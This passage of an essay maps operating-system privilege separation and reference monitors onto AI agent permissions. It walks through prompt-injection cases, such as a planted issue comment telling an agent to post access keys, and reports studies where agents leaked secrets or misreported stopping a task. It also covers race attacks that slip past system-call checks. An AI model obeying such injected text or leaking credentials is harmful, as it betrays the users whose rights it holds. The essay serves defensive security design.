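# Operating-system privilege separation and reference monitors as a model for AI agent permissions

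## What operating systems protect and what a tool-using agent does

Privilege separation divides a computer's software into a small part that controls the whole machine and a larger part that must request what it needs from the small part. A reference monitor is the mechanism that checks each request. Both ideas come from operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs, and arose when several people first had to share one machine. Security researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI agents, which are language models that call tools in a loop to carry out a task. An agent may read files, run commands, browse websites or send messages, and nobody specifies its steps in advance.

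### Sharing one machine

At the start of the 1960s, a large computer ran one job at a time. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) handed in decks of punched cards, which operators copied to tape, as Walden and Van Vleck describe in *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (2011). Users needed little protection from each other because memory held only one user's program at a time. But the system was frustrating to use, because one typing mistake aborted the job and the programmer could wait hours to try again.

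MIT developed the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS), which Fernando Corbató and two colleagues first demonstrated in November 1961. A supervisor program stayed in memory and ran each user's program in turn for a brief interval, so several people at typewriter terminals could work at once. By 1965, according to Multicians, a history site for MIT's time-sharing systems, CTSS had hundreds of registered users and served up to 30 at a time on each of two machines. The users' programs took turns in the same memory, and their files were stored on the same disk.

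The standard IBM computer had no memory protection, and nothing stopped a user's program from sending raw commands to the tape drives and disks, as Corbató recalled in *On Building Systems That Will Fail*, his 1991 Turing Award lecture. IBM therefore modified the processor. It added registers that marked out the range of memory the current program could access, and only the supervisor could set them. It also added a second operating mode for user programs, in which the processor rejected input and output instructions and handed control to the supervisor.

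This did not prevent every mishap. One afternoon in 1966, everyone who logged in to CTSS saw the complete password file instead of the usual message of the day. The text editor kept its working copy under one fixed file name, which was safe only if one person at a time worked in a directory. Colleagues had persuaded Corbató to lift that limit for the system's own directory, promising to be careful, but a mistake there swapped the two files. The staff spent the next twelve hours changing passwords. The system had printed whatever file had the message's name, as designed, and no memory boundary had failed.

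The US military had a similar problem with higher stakes. It had traditionally isolated the whole computer in a place outsiders could not enter, but remote terminals made that useless. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970), a Defense Department task force report, concluded that a shared system must protect each user from interference by other users and by the system itself.

In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) described how one user can interfere with another by destroying or altering their data, reading or copying it without permission, or degrading their service, for example by using up all the disk space. He then pointed out that the reasons for wanting protection are just as strong if "user" is replaced with "program", which makes his work relevant to agents. An honest user may run a program that contains a bug, or one that somebody else wrote for their own purposes, so the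 system has to restrain the program as well as the user.

### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Operating-system designers describe access in terms of subjects and objects. A subject requests access, and an object is what it requests access to, such as a file, a printer or another process. The subject is usually a process, which is a running program together with its memory and a record of how far it has run. Lampson, who called subjects "domains", arranged subjects and objects in an access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. Here is a small invented matrix for Ana and Ben, who share a machine that copies everybody's files to tape at night.

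| | Ana's thesis | Ben's program | Backup tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's editor | owner, read, write | – | – |
| Ben's editor | read | owner, read, write | – |
| Backup process | read | read | write |

An empty cell means no access. When Ben's editor tries to write to Ana's thesis, the system looks up the cell, finds "read" but no "write", and refuses. The backup process can read both people's work but alter only the tape, so a bug in it cannot ruin the originals. The "owner" entry lets its holder add rights in the same column, which is how Ana let Ben read her thesis. Lampson also attached a flag to each right to show whether its holder may pass it on. Without the flag, he noted, a subject could not stop a half-debugged program under its control from giving access away.

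Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems do not store the whole matrix. They can store each column with its object, as an access control list, or each row with its subject, as a set of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and grants the right to use it.

The lookup is reliable only if the request correctly identifies its sender. Lampson illustrated this with an imagined system in which processes communicate only by messages, and the system puts the sender's number at the front of each one. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender can write anything it likes after the first number but cannot change that number.

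The entries in the matrix are a policy, the rules that fix which subjects may do what to which objects. The mechanism is the hardware and code that look up the entries and block any access they don't allow. Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) made this distinction in *HYDRA*, a paper on an experimental operating system at Carnegie Mellon University: "protection is a mechanism; security is a policy". They kept the two apart so that people who built on their system could choose their own policies. Even a flawless mechanism will enforce a mistaken policy, so if Ana had given Ben write access by mistake, he could have overwritten her thesis.

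Much of the mechanism is in the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls every resource. The CTSS supervisor played this role. Other programs use the kernel's services through fixed entry points called system calls. The kernel, the processor and every other component whose failure would break the security policy form the trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that security depends on these components, not that they are trustworthy. A small trusted computing base is easier to inspect for mistakes, and the first CTSS supervisor was only about 22 kilobytes.

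### Eight design principles

Small or not, these mechanisms kept failing. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, reported that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended the same way, with users able to write programs that obtained information they had no right to see. Nobody had a complete method for excluding flaws from a large system. As a substitute they offered eight principles from experience:

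- Economy of mechanism: keep the design so small and simple that people can inspect it line by line.
- Fail-safe defaults: refuse access unless a rule grants it.
- Complete mediation: check every access to every object.
- Open design: rely on keys or passwords that owners can guard, never on attackers' ignorance of how the protection works.
- Separation of privilege: where feasible, require two keys instead of one, so that different people or programs can hold them.
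- Least privilege: give every program and every user only the rights that the job needs.
- Least common mechanism: minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on.
- Psychological acceptability: make the protection so easy to use that people apply it correctly as a matter of routine.

Saltzer and Schroeder presented these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, but it may be fine.

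Least privilege, complete mediation and separation of privilege matter most for agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) names the same three as examples of what computer security can offer people who build agents. Least privilege limits the damage when a program errs. Complete mediation enforces that limit by checking every access against the program's rights. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which Lampson's unforgeable first number is meant to provide. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, separation of privilege ensures that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise the protected information. This matters for agents because language models are particularly vulnerable to deception.

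In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security practice, but that complete mediation had failed to thrive. Agent permissions modeled on operating systems therefore rely on at least one principle that has proved hard to follow in ordinary computing.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input and executes the operations specified in the model's output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (January 2026) describes this division for Codex, the company's software-writing agent. The two parts are separable, since the Codex command-line harness can work with other companies' models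 through a compatible interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

Christodorescu and colleagues discuss an agent that works on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An issue on GitLab is a numbered page where people report a fault or plan a change. Their user gives the agent two commands, one to summarise issue 745 and one to post a comment there saying that the work is done. Suppose the user asks for both at once.

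1. The harness builds the model's input, a long text that contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model emits a tool call, a structured request to run an operation. Here the operation is to fetch the page for issue 745.
3. The harness runs the call, and GitLab returns the page.
4. The harness adds the text of the page to the model's input and runs the model again.
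5. The model emits a second tool call, to post the comment. The harness runs it and adds the result to the input. On the next pass the model produces the summary without requesting a tool, and the loop ends.

Many tasks take more rounds than this. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a request to fix one bug might lead the agent to read several files, run the existing tests, edit the code, test it again, correct a style error and test a third time. The article also lists managing permissions among the harness's functions. The harness receives each tool call before it runs, so it is a natural place to check permissions.

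In the access matrix, the agent is a subject and issue 745 is an object. In the row of permissions that Christodorescu and colleagues specify for the commenting task, the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but may access nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. An agent that works through the user's logged-in browser has a far longer row unless someone restricts it, because it can open every project the user can.

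### Prompt injection

In step 4, the harness copies text from the issue page into the model's input, and other people wrote much of that text. Suppose one of them left a comment saying that anybody who handles this issue must first open the project's private settings and paste the access keys into a reply. The model may then emit one tool call that opens the settings and another that posts the keys where the commenter can read them. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input, often through a web page, file or tool result, that the model follows as an instruction. The attacker here needs no programming skill or access to the user's machine, only the ability to write a comment.

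Prompt injection arises because the standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's comment all reach the model as one run of text. Conventional systems enforce such distinctions. Lampson's imaginary system attached the true sender's identity to every message, and many processors can mark a region of memory as data and never execute its contents. A harness can add labels showing each passage's source, but nothing compels the model to act on them. Developers train models to disregard instructions from untrusted text, but Christodorescu and colleagues object that this guarantee holds only with a probability that depends on the input. If that training is the only defence, the model is part of the trusted computing base.

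Developers also can't forbid the model to act on anything it reads in a tool result. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good agent will read and summarise both, even though the user never mentioned the second. A tool's documentation also has to change what the agent does, because the agent learns from it how to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this useful behaviour from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. They compare the problem to programs that load extra code while they run. Web browsers do this on almost every page. They confine the scripts they load in sandboxes (environments enforced from outside a program that limit what it can reach) and restrict which data each script may read.

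This kind of confinement does not depend on knowing what a program will do. The designers of CTSS could not predict how a student's program would behave, and did not need to, because the memory registers blocked stray writes whatever their cause. A check on tool calls could likewise work regardless of why the model made them. But Ana's editor needed the same few rights every day, and anyone could confirm this by reading its code. An agent has no such fixed code to read. It chooses its actions during the task, partly based on text that strangers supply, and the rights it needs change with each request. This raises the question of which of the old protections still work when the model chooses the actions.

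## Kernel mode, user mode and where an agent's privilege boundary lies

The second operating mode that IBM added to MIT's computer for CTSS is now standard. A processor executes every instruction it has in kernel mode, but in user mode it blocks the privileged ones, such as those that halt the machine, control a device or change which memory a program can reach. The kernel runs in kernel mode, while Ana's editor and any agent she installs run in user mode.

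Memory protection keeps this division in place. The processor translates every address a program uses through page tables, which map the program's addresses to blocks of physical memory. The tables also mark whether each block is readable, writable or executable, and whether only kernel-mode code may access it. Ana's editor cannot reach the memory of Ben's editor because its page tables don't map to that memory, and only the kernel can change the tables. Memory protection and the restriction on privileged instructions depend on each other. A program that could overwrite the kernel's code could run any code in kernel mode, and a program that could execute privileged instructions could rewrite the page tables and reach the kernel's code.

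Multics, which succeeded CTSS at MIT, had more than two privilege levels. *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (Schroeder and Saltzer, 1972) describes a processor that surrounds each computation with concentric rings of decreasing privilege. The processor validated every reference across a ring boundary, and a program could call a procedure in a more privileged ring without first handing control to the supervisor. Multics used eight rings, with ring 0 the most privileged, according to study notes on the paper. Each memory segment recorded the outermost ring that could read it and the outermost that could write it. Execution usually had an inner limit too, which kept code in the most privileged rings from accidentally running something an unprivileged user had written.

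Most current systems have gone back to two levels. The x86 processors in many PCs and servers offer four rings, but Linux and Windows use only ring 0, for the kernel, and ring 3, for programs. "Ring 0" has therefore become another name for kernel mode.

### How an ordinary program writes a file

Suppose Ana saves her thesis on a Linux machine. Her editor cannot command the disk, so it has to ask the kernel.

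1. The editor puts the number of the "open" system call in a processor register, along with the address of the file's name and a flag that requests write access.
2. It executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode and continues at an address the kernel fixed when the machine started. This transfer is a trap. The editor can trigger it but cannot choose where in the kernel it lands.
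3. The kernel copies the file name into its own memory, so that the program cannot swap the name after the check. It looks up in its own records which user the process belongs to, and compares that user with the permissions stored with the file.
4. If the user may write to the file, the kernel adds it to a table of the process's open files and returns a small number, called a file descriptor, that stands for the entry. Otherwise it returns an error code. In both cases the processor goes back to user mode.
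5. The editor makes a second system call, "write", with the descriptor, the address of the text and its length. The kernel checks that the descriptor allows writing and that the text lies in the editor's own memory. It then copies the text, arranges for the disk to store it, and returns the number of bytes it accepted.

If Ben's editor tries to write to the same file, the comparison in step 3 fails regardless of the editor's code, because the kernel takes the requester's identity from its own records. Those records serve the same purpose as the unforgeable number in Lampson's message system.

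However, the comparison uses Ana's identity, not her editor's. Every program she starts inherits that identity, so a game she downloaded could overwrite the thesis as easily as the editor can. Ana is therefore much less protected from her own programs than from Ben.

### Splitting one program in two

Some programs need high privilege but must also read untrusted input. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer, accepts connections from the internet. To serve them, it must prove the computer's identity with a secret key, open terminals and start processes as the user. These operations require the rights of the superuser, the Unix account that may do almost anything. OpenSSH once ran entirely with those rights, so an attacker who exploited a single error in the code that handled network messages could take over the machine.

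*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) splits OpenSSH into a privileged parent process, called the monitor, and an unprivileged child that the monitor starts for each connection. Before handling any network data, the child moves into an empty directory where it cannot create files and takes on a user identity that nobody else uses. It then processes all the network traffic. A sandbox around the program would have been a poor fix, because whether OpenSSH should open a terminal depends on whether the user has logged in, and only OpenSSH has that information.

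When the child needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a short message containing a length, a one-byte code for the type of request, and the details. The monitor keeps one table of the requests that are valid before login and another of those valid afterwards. If the child sends anything else, the monitor shuts down. The monitor's replies reveal as little as possible. For example, the child can request a signature made with the secret key, but it never receives the key. When the child needs a terminal it isn't allowed to open, the monitor opens it and passes over the file descriptor, which works as a capability for that one terminal.

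This design limited the damage from programming errors in the unprivileged code. In a buffer overflow, for example, input too long for its allotted memory overwrites other memory and can give an attacker control of the program. Here the attacker would control only a process with no files and no special rights. Provos and his colleagues found that the separation contained earlier OpenSSH bugs that had led to full compromise, as well as some that were unknown when they wrote it. It does not protect against errors in the monitor, and they did not address attacks that only exhaust the machine's resources. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

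Both processes run in user mode, and the kernel already prevented one user's process from controlling another's, so the design needed no new hardware or kernel changes. But someone had to identify which code in the program reads strangers' input and which code needs privilege, and then put the two in separate processes.

### The same file write in a coding agent

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to correct the references in her thesis. After reading the thesis and a few web pages, the model emits a tool call that specifies the file-writing tool, the path of the thesis and the new text. Depending on its settings, the harness may check the path, ask Ana to approve the change, or do neither. The harness then makes the same two system calls as the editor did. The kernel allows the write because the process belongs to Ana and she has permission to write to the file.

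Every kernel check still runs, but the checks would produce the same result if a sentence on one of the web pages had led the model to overwrite Ana's thesis with nonsense. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a prompt injection inside a tool's output is well-formed data, so it breaks no rule about system calls. The paper compares the kernel to a network filter that inspects packets but cannot recognise a malicious database command inside one.

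*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an agent running at ring 0. The phrase is a metaphor, since the agent's processes run in ring 3 like any other program and cannot read Ben's private files. Their point is that Ana's account has no lower privilege level for untrusted material, so any request the model makes can use all of her rights, even if a web page prompted it.

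Some agents are restricted by default. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox to limit where the agent can write, and Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user for approval. Li and his colleagues accept that such measures reduce the agent's authority, but object that they apply to the agent as a whole and create no second privilege level inside it. If the sandbox lets the agent edit the thesis, the web page's author can edit it through the agent.

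OpenSSH gave almost no rights to the component that read strangers' input. In a coding agent, the model reads strangers' input and also selects the operations that run with the user's rights. Moving the model into a separate process would not separate these two roles, and the model usually runs on another company's servers already. OpenSSH's monitor was effective because it accepted only a few kinds of request. Its designers could list them because the login procedure is the same every time. A coding agent's tools usually include a shell, through which the model can request nearly anything Ana could type, so even a monitor in the right place can add little protection.

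### Kernel, user or processor

Researchers who compare agents to operating systems disagree about which part of the operating system the model corresponds to. The choice determines which components have to be trustworthy.

One answer is to treat the model as the kernel. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed an "LLM OS" of this kind in a 2023 talk, and a position paper on AIOS, an operating system for agents, took a similar view the same year. In Li and colleagues' summary of these proposals, the model's input is the working memory and the tools are the peripheral devices. The boundary then runs between the model and everyone who sends it requests, and the model decides which to grant. This describes well how an agent coordinates its work, but it is a bad plan for security. People can inspect a kernel's code, and a kernel does not treat the contents of a file as instructions to follow.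 Neither is true of a model, yet this plan would make it the most trusted component in the system. Li and colleagues note, however, that neither proposal addressed which protections an agent has.

The AIOS software works differently from the metaphor. Its kernel schedules resources for agents, which run on top of it as applications. The AgentKernel design of Zou and colleagues also puts a layer between agents and the ordinary operating system. All input to the model and all outgoing actions must pass through this layer. Zou and colleagues want it to be separate because existing governance tools often run in the same process as the agent they govern, without the kind of process boundary that OpenSSH relied on.

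In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, and tools to system calls. They argue that a harness must enforce its rules even if someone has manipulated the model, just as an operating system must stay secure even if a user falls for a phishing email. The privilege boundary therefore belongs between the model and the harness. They also want boundaries between tasks. In the agents they studied, successive tools shared one model context, so one tool's output could influence how the next tool was used. They suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs, much as the kernel gives each process its own memory.

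This comparison has a gap, because an operating system mainly protects users from each other and lets a deceived user delete all of their own files. If the model runs with Ana's rights, even a perfect kernel will let it delete the thesis. To prevent this, the model would have to run as a separate user with fewer rights than Ana, and somebody would have to decide which rights to give it.

Li and his colleagues treat the model and its input together as the processor. A processor executes whatever instructions reach it without judging whether they are legitimate, so an operating system has to control what surrounds it. This puts the privilege boundary in the harness. They propose rules that prevent the contents of a file or tool result from ever authorising an action on their own, and limits on the authority an agent holds by default.

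The comparison between a model and a processor fails on privilege enforcement. A processor has a mode setting and page tables and enforces both on every instruction, but a model has no equivalent for separating instructions from data. The comparison also fits poorly with the paper's claim elsewhere that the model has taken over scheduling, the choice of what to do next, because scheduling is the kernel's job in an operating system.

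Even so, the user and processor comparisons lead to much the same design. In both, the model's output is a request from an untrusted source, and ordinary code outside the model decides whether to grant it. I put most weight on that agreement because it does not depend on either comparison being exact.

### A map of 116 mechanisms

Li and colleagues wanted to find out how much of an operating system's protection an agent has. They listed 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems from standard textbooks before looking at agents, so the list includes protections that research on agents might never have named. They then searched for a counterpart to each mechanism in the documentation and available source code of five agents, and in research published since 2022.

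| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | Works in essentially the same way | Reading and writing files |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | Kernel and user mode, which survive only as a convention in the prompt |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
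| Mutated | 14 | Exists, but behaves differently | Scheduling, because the model chooses the next action |
| Novel | 9 | Raises a problem that operating systems do not have | Tokens, the units of text that models process, which are computing effort and money at once |

The first four verdicts add up to 116. Nine mechanisms are labelled "novel" in addition to another verdict: six missing, two mutated and one degraded. Privilege rings, for instance, are both missing and novel.

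Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over, seven provide functions and only four provide protection. Those four are separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks, which are pieces of code that the harness runs before or after a tool call. All four act at the boundary between the agent and the host computer. Li and his colleagues conclude that agents acquired the functions of an operating system within about three years, but few of its protections. They say this happened because operating-system designers expected programs to be hostile, while agent developers treated the model as a cooperative component.

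The totals are inexact. A privilege ring and a debugger count as one mechanism each, although they differ greatly in importance for security. Some items appear twice, such as control groups, a Linux feature that limits the resources a set of processes can use. "Missing" means only that the agent itself lacks the mechanism. Linux can still limit the memory or number of processes of any program, including an agent, if somebody sets the limit from outside.

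The evidence also varies. The researchers judged 84 of the mechanisms from their own analysis of documentation and design. They tested 25 in experiments and cited published evidence for 10, three of which they also tested. A "missing" verdict for an untested mechanism means that they found nothing, which doesn't prove that nothing exists.

### Thirteen experiments on three coding agents

The experiments examined where Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI each enforce a boundary, who writes the stored information that the agent later relies on, and what tasks and sub-agents inherit. Li and his colleagues chose mechanisms that they could not judge from documentation alone and could test safely.

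Each run began in a fresh container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes) that had no internet access. The researchers used one fixed version of each product and tested its permission modes separately, from the default mode to one that bypasses approval. All three products used the model GPT-6.1 Sol.

In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model. If a forbidden call succeeded, the harness had failed to block it, regardless of how good a model's judgement might be. In other runs, the real model decided what to do, five times for each combination of conditions, to show whether the behaviour occurred in practice. In a third kind of run, used in one experiment, a script played the agent and a real model judged its actions.

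The researchers judged the results by inspecting the container, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In one case, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the product had refused to run. They also counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 57% even when all five agree.

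Of the 25 verdicts, 16 matched the earlier analysis, seven became more precise, and two changed from missing to degraded. One of those two changes concerned process identity. An operating system gives every process a number, which other programs can use to stop it. The agents did have identifiers for their background tasks, but these were not always reliable. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a task while the process was still running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

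Another experiment showed a limit of the kernel's own protection. Each process has separate memory, but on Linux a process can normally read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. These variables are settings that a process receives when it starts, and they often include secret keys. None of the three products blocked such reads. When the researchers asked the real model to read such a secret, it printed the value in all five runs in Codex CLI and in four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI it masked the value every time, though the harness did not force it to.

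An operating system maintains a clock that ordinary programs can read but not set, whereas an agent receives the date as text. A false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because the model checked the computer's clock. But it accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. Here too, the protection that worked depended on the model's behavior, and another model might not check the clock.

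### Attacks on four open agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that act as general assistants on a user's own machine, and left out coding agents on the grounds that their environments are more tightly controlled. OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025, can connect a model to files, a shell, email, calendars and messaging accounts. IronClaw reimplements the idea with security as its main goal and runs tools in sandboxes. Nanobot keeps its core loop under 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

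The researchers tried 16 attacks. In 11, the attacker could send the agent messages, and in the other five, the attacker had written a skill, an add-on package of instructions and sometimes programs. The researchers restored a clean virtual machine before each test and used monitoring inside the Linux kernel to record what the agent did. For each agent, the table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded.

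| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over which commands and code run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web access | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
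| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, which does not use it by default, fell to all five attacks in that category, while the other three agents together fell to only two. But a sandbox around the agent did little to separate the people and skills inside it. All four agents disclosed one user's secret to another and sent unsolicited messages to outsiders. IronClaw's total of seven overstates its security, because four of the attacks targeted features it lacks.

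The test was demanding, because Pirch and his colleagues counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three trials. The table therefore does not show how often an attack would succeed. They mostly used the recommended default settings, which a careful administrator could improve on. They defend this choice by arguing that security should not depend on the user's expertise, which seems right for software that so many people install at home.

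Changing the model affected some agents more than others. The main results come from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that followed instructions readily. When the researchers repeated the attacks with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the number that succeeded dropped from all 16 to five against OpenClaw, and from seven to six against IronClaw, although the prompts were not adapted to the new model. The attack that IronClaw newly resisted was an attempt to obtain another user's secret. The harness still let GPT-5.5 retrieve the secret, but the model redacted part of it in the reply.

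## The reference monitor and the demand that every action be checked

Computer security has had a standard for checking mechanisms since 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force described what such a mechanism must do before anyone relies on it. A harness that relies on the model's judgment to protect a secret does not meet that standard.

### Anderson's three criteria

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that no available system was safe enough for this. The panel worried most about a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take over the machine. Manufacturers had "never considered other than a benign environment", so their controls caught little besides accidents. Operating-system designers in 1972 therefore commonly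 showed the same trust that Li and his colleagues criticise in agent developers.

One way to test a system was to have a "tiger team" attack it, and then to repair the flaws the team found. Anderson objected that finding some flaws gives no assurance that the team has found them all, and that finding none leaves the system's security unknown. Repairs could not provide that assurance, because without a common set of principles nobody could tell which parts of an operating system needed a check. Designers therefore had to build security in from the start and make it complete.

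The design that the panel recommended centres on the reference monitor. A reference is any attempt by a subject to use an object, and the monitor decides whether to allow it. According to Peter Denning, a computer scientist, Anderson took the idea from a paper that Denning and G. Scott Graham had presented the same year. It sets three criteria:

- Always invoked: the monitor checks every access, and no path leads around it.
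- Tamper-proof: the programs it governs cannot alter it.
- Verifiable: it is small and simple enough for people to show that it works correctly.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, published three years later, restates the first criterion. That criterion is the hardest to satisfy by adding checks, because a program can bypass any number of correct checks by using a single unchecked path.

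### An audit of agent defences

Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of agent defence against these criteria. The first four in the table try to make the model itself behave. The other seven act on the model's output or limit what it can reach.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions | No | No | No |
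| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it | No | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy, which trains the model to rank developers' instructions above users' and tools' | Partly | No | No |
| StruQ and SecAlign, which train the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Information-flow control, or a second model that handles untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Partly |
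| Capabilities that limit which tools the agent can call | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A rule language that a program enforces at run time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring that predicts violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They conclude that every defence in the first group fails all three criteria "by construction", meaning that better wording or training could not fix it. But they grade two of the four defences as partly passing the first criterion. The claim is worth testing one criterion at a time.

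Suppose Ana's coding agent has a standing instruction never to write outside her thesis folder. The instruction is in the prompt every time the model runs, but nothing checks the model's output against it. If the model emits a tool call that writes elsewhere, the harness executes it, because the instruction affects only what the model generates. A reference monitor must check every request before allowing access to the object. A sentence in the prompt cannot do this, so it fails the requirement that the monitor always be invoked.

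Whether these defences resist tampering is less clear. Someone who writes a malicious web page cannot edit the model's trained weights or Ana's instruction, which the harness inserts again on every pass, but can add text to the same input that persuades the model to disregard the instruction. Ben's files cannot change how the kernel interprets the permissions on Ana's thesis, so the comparison still counts against rules in a prompt. It counts less firmly against the instruction hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign, because how easily injected text overrides trained behaviour depends on how well the training worked, and that has to be settled by experiment rather than by definition.

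The third criterion is the most damaging. Nobody has a method to show how a large language model will respond to every possible input, so nobody can show that it will always obey a rule. Until such a method exists, the criterion excludes trained defences as well as written ones.

The claim is therefore right about written rules and overstated about training. A defence that fails the criteria can still be useful. Changing only the model stopped most of the attacks that Pirch and his colleagues tried on OpenClaw. But a reference monitor has to stop an attacker who can try as often as they like, and a lower success rate does not do that.

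The generous grades in the lower half need the same scrutiny. Li and colleagues define "verifiable" by whether somebody can check the policy in advance. This standard is easier to meet than Anderson's demand for a small mechanism, so a host sandbox passes even though the Linux kernel behind it has tens of millions of lines of code. They also qualify the first column, because a check outside the model is unavoidable only on the path it covers. The placement of a check determines how many paths it covers, as operating-system designers learned from some serious mistakes.

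### Hooks inside the Linux kernel

A Linux program can act on a file in many ways, such as opening it, shortening it, deleting it, mapping it into memory, or renaming another file over it. A policy that blocks only "open for writing" would not protect Ana's thesis, because a program could write nonsense to a new file in the same folder and then rename that file over the thesis.

Linux Security Modules, a framework that became part of the standard kernel in 2003, places hooks inside the kernel at the points where it is about to use an object. A hook is a call to a separate security module, which holds the policy. If Ana's editor opens her thesis, the steps are these:

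1. The kernel follows the file's path and finds its own internal record of the file.
2. It applies the ordinary permission check.
3. If that check passes, the hook gives the security module the process's identity, the internal record and the requested operation.
4. The module allows or refuses the operation, and the kernel proceeds or returns an error.

The hooks mostly add restrictions, so a faulty module can refuse too much but can rarely grant what the ordinary check denied. SELinux and other modules supply different policies through the same hooks. *ContractWarden* (2026) uses the hooks to confine AI agents, running checks when a process opens, creates, shortens, deletes or renames a file.

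This arrangement is only as complete as the set of hooks, which kernel developers placed by hand. In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), Xiaolan Zhang, Antony Edwards and Trent Jaeger searched for missing hooks with a tool that checks how a program uses its data types. They labelled each sensitive object "unchecked" when the kernel first obtained it and "checked" once it had passed through a hook, and they required every sensitive operation to accept only checked objects. The tool could then report each place where an unchecked object could reach such an operation, without running the kernel.

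One exploitable flaw was in the code for locking files. The kernel looked up the file behind a program's file descriptor and passed it to the hook for checking, but then looked up the descriptor again to set the lock. Between the two lookups, another thread of the same program could make the descriptor refer to a different file. The kernel would then lock a file that the hook had never checked, even though the hook was in place and worked correctly.

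### Why checks around system calls failed

Before such hooks were widely available, researchers tried to add protection from outside by wrapping system calls in code that intercepted each request and passed it to the kernel only if it looked acceptable. A wrapper needs few changes to the kernel and sits at the one boundary that every program must cross, so it seems to satisfy the first criterion.

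Tal Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) explains why checking system calls with a wrapper often failed, drawing on experience with a sandbox called Janus. To judge a request, a wrapper needs facts that the kernel holds, such as which folder a relative path starts from. If the wrapper keeps its own copy of those facts, the copy can become inaccurate. The wrapper's developer may also overlook an indirect route, such as a system call that receives an open file from another process. The facts can also change after the check but before the kernel carries out the request.

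Robert Watson turned the last problem into working attacks in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007). Suppose a wrapper allows a program to open its notes but not Ana's thesis. The program runs two threads, which share memory:

1. The first thread calls "open" and supplies the address in memory where the name of the notes file is stored.
2. The wrapper reads the name at that address and approves it.
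3. The second thread replaces the name at that address with the name of the thesis.
4. The kernel reads the address for itself and opens the thesis.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The kernel's own check avoids it by using a single copy of the name, but a wrapper and the kernel each read the name from the program's memory, and their copies can differ. Watson defeated three wrapper systems this way. On machines with several processors, the second thread ran at the same time as the wrapper. On single-processor machines, he arranged for part of the request to be on disk, and the second thread acted while the kernel paused to fetch it.

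Copying a file's name is not enough if the name can later refer to a different file. On Unix systems, a symbolic link is a file that redirects to another file, so a program can get approval for a link to a harmless file and then point the link at a different one. Linux Security Modules avoid this race because the hook receives the file the kernel has already found, rather than its name.

### Tool-call checks have the same weakness

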